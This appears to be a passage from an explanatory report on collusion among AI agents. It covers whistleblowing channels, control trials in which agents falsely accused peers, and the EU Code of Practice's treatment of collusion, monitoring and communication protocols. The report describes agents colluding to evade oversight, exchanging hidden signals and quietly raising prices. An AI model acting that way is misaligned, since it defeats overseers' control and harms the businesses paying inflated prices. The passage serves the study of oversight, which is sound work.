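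Overseers of people also rely on insiders to report collusion. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* lists rewards for whistleblowers, anonymous hotlines and leniency programmes, which reduce the penalty for participants who confess. AI agents sometimes blow the whistle too, as in the case study by Paglieri and co-authors, and a clear reporting channel might encourage more of them to do so. However, the overseer would have to check each report before acting on it, because agents can mistake innocent peers for colluders, as they did in Kaushik and colleagues' control trials.

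### What the EU's Code of Practice requires

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice explicitly mentions collusion between models. Developers can voluntarily use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The European Commission says the code's safety chapter concerns only the small number of companies that provide the most advanced models.

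Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* lists "colluding" with other AI models or systems among the tendencies that could cause systemic risks, meaning risks large enough to affect the whole EU market. Developers that sign the Code commit to considering these tendencies when they identify a model's risks. But collusion is not one of the four risks they must always assess, which are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Loss of control could cover agents that collude to evade oversight, but it probably would not cover two agents that quietly raise the price of office supplies.

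The chapter sets no test for collusion and no acceptable rate. Its examples of possible safety measures include ways to identify models, specialised protocols for communication between agents, and tools for monitoring incidents. A standard protocol could limit hidden signals, as a fixed form does, and reliable identification would help an overseer measure favouritism, but the Code lets developers choose which measures to use. The rules behind the Code took effect on 2 August 2025. According to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission could begin to enforce them on 2 August 2026.

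These commitments apply to the companies that provide models, not to every business that uses them. The purchasing company would still have to decide whether to rotate its suppliers' agents, restrict their messages or send decoys, and it would have to accept the resulting harm to its honest dealings.
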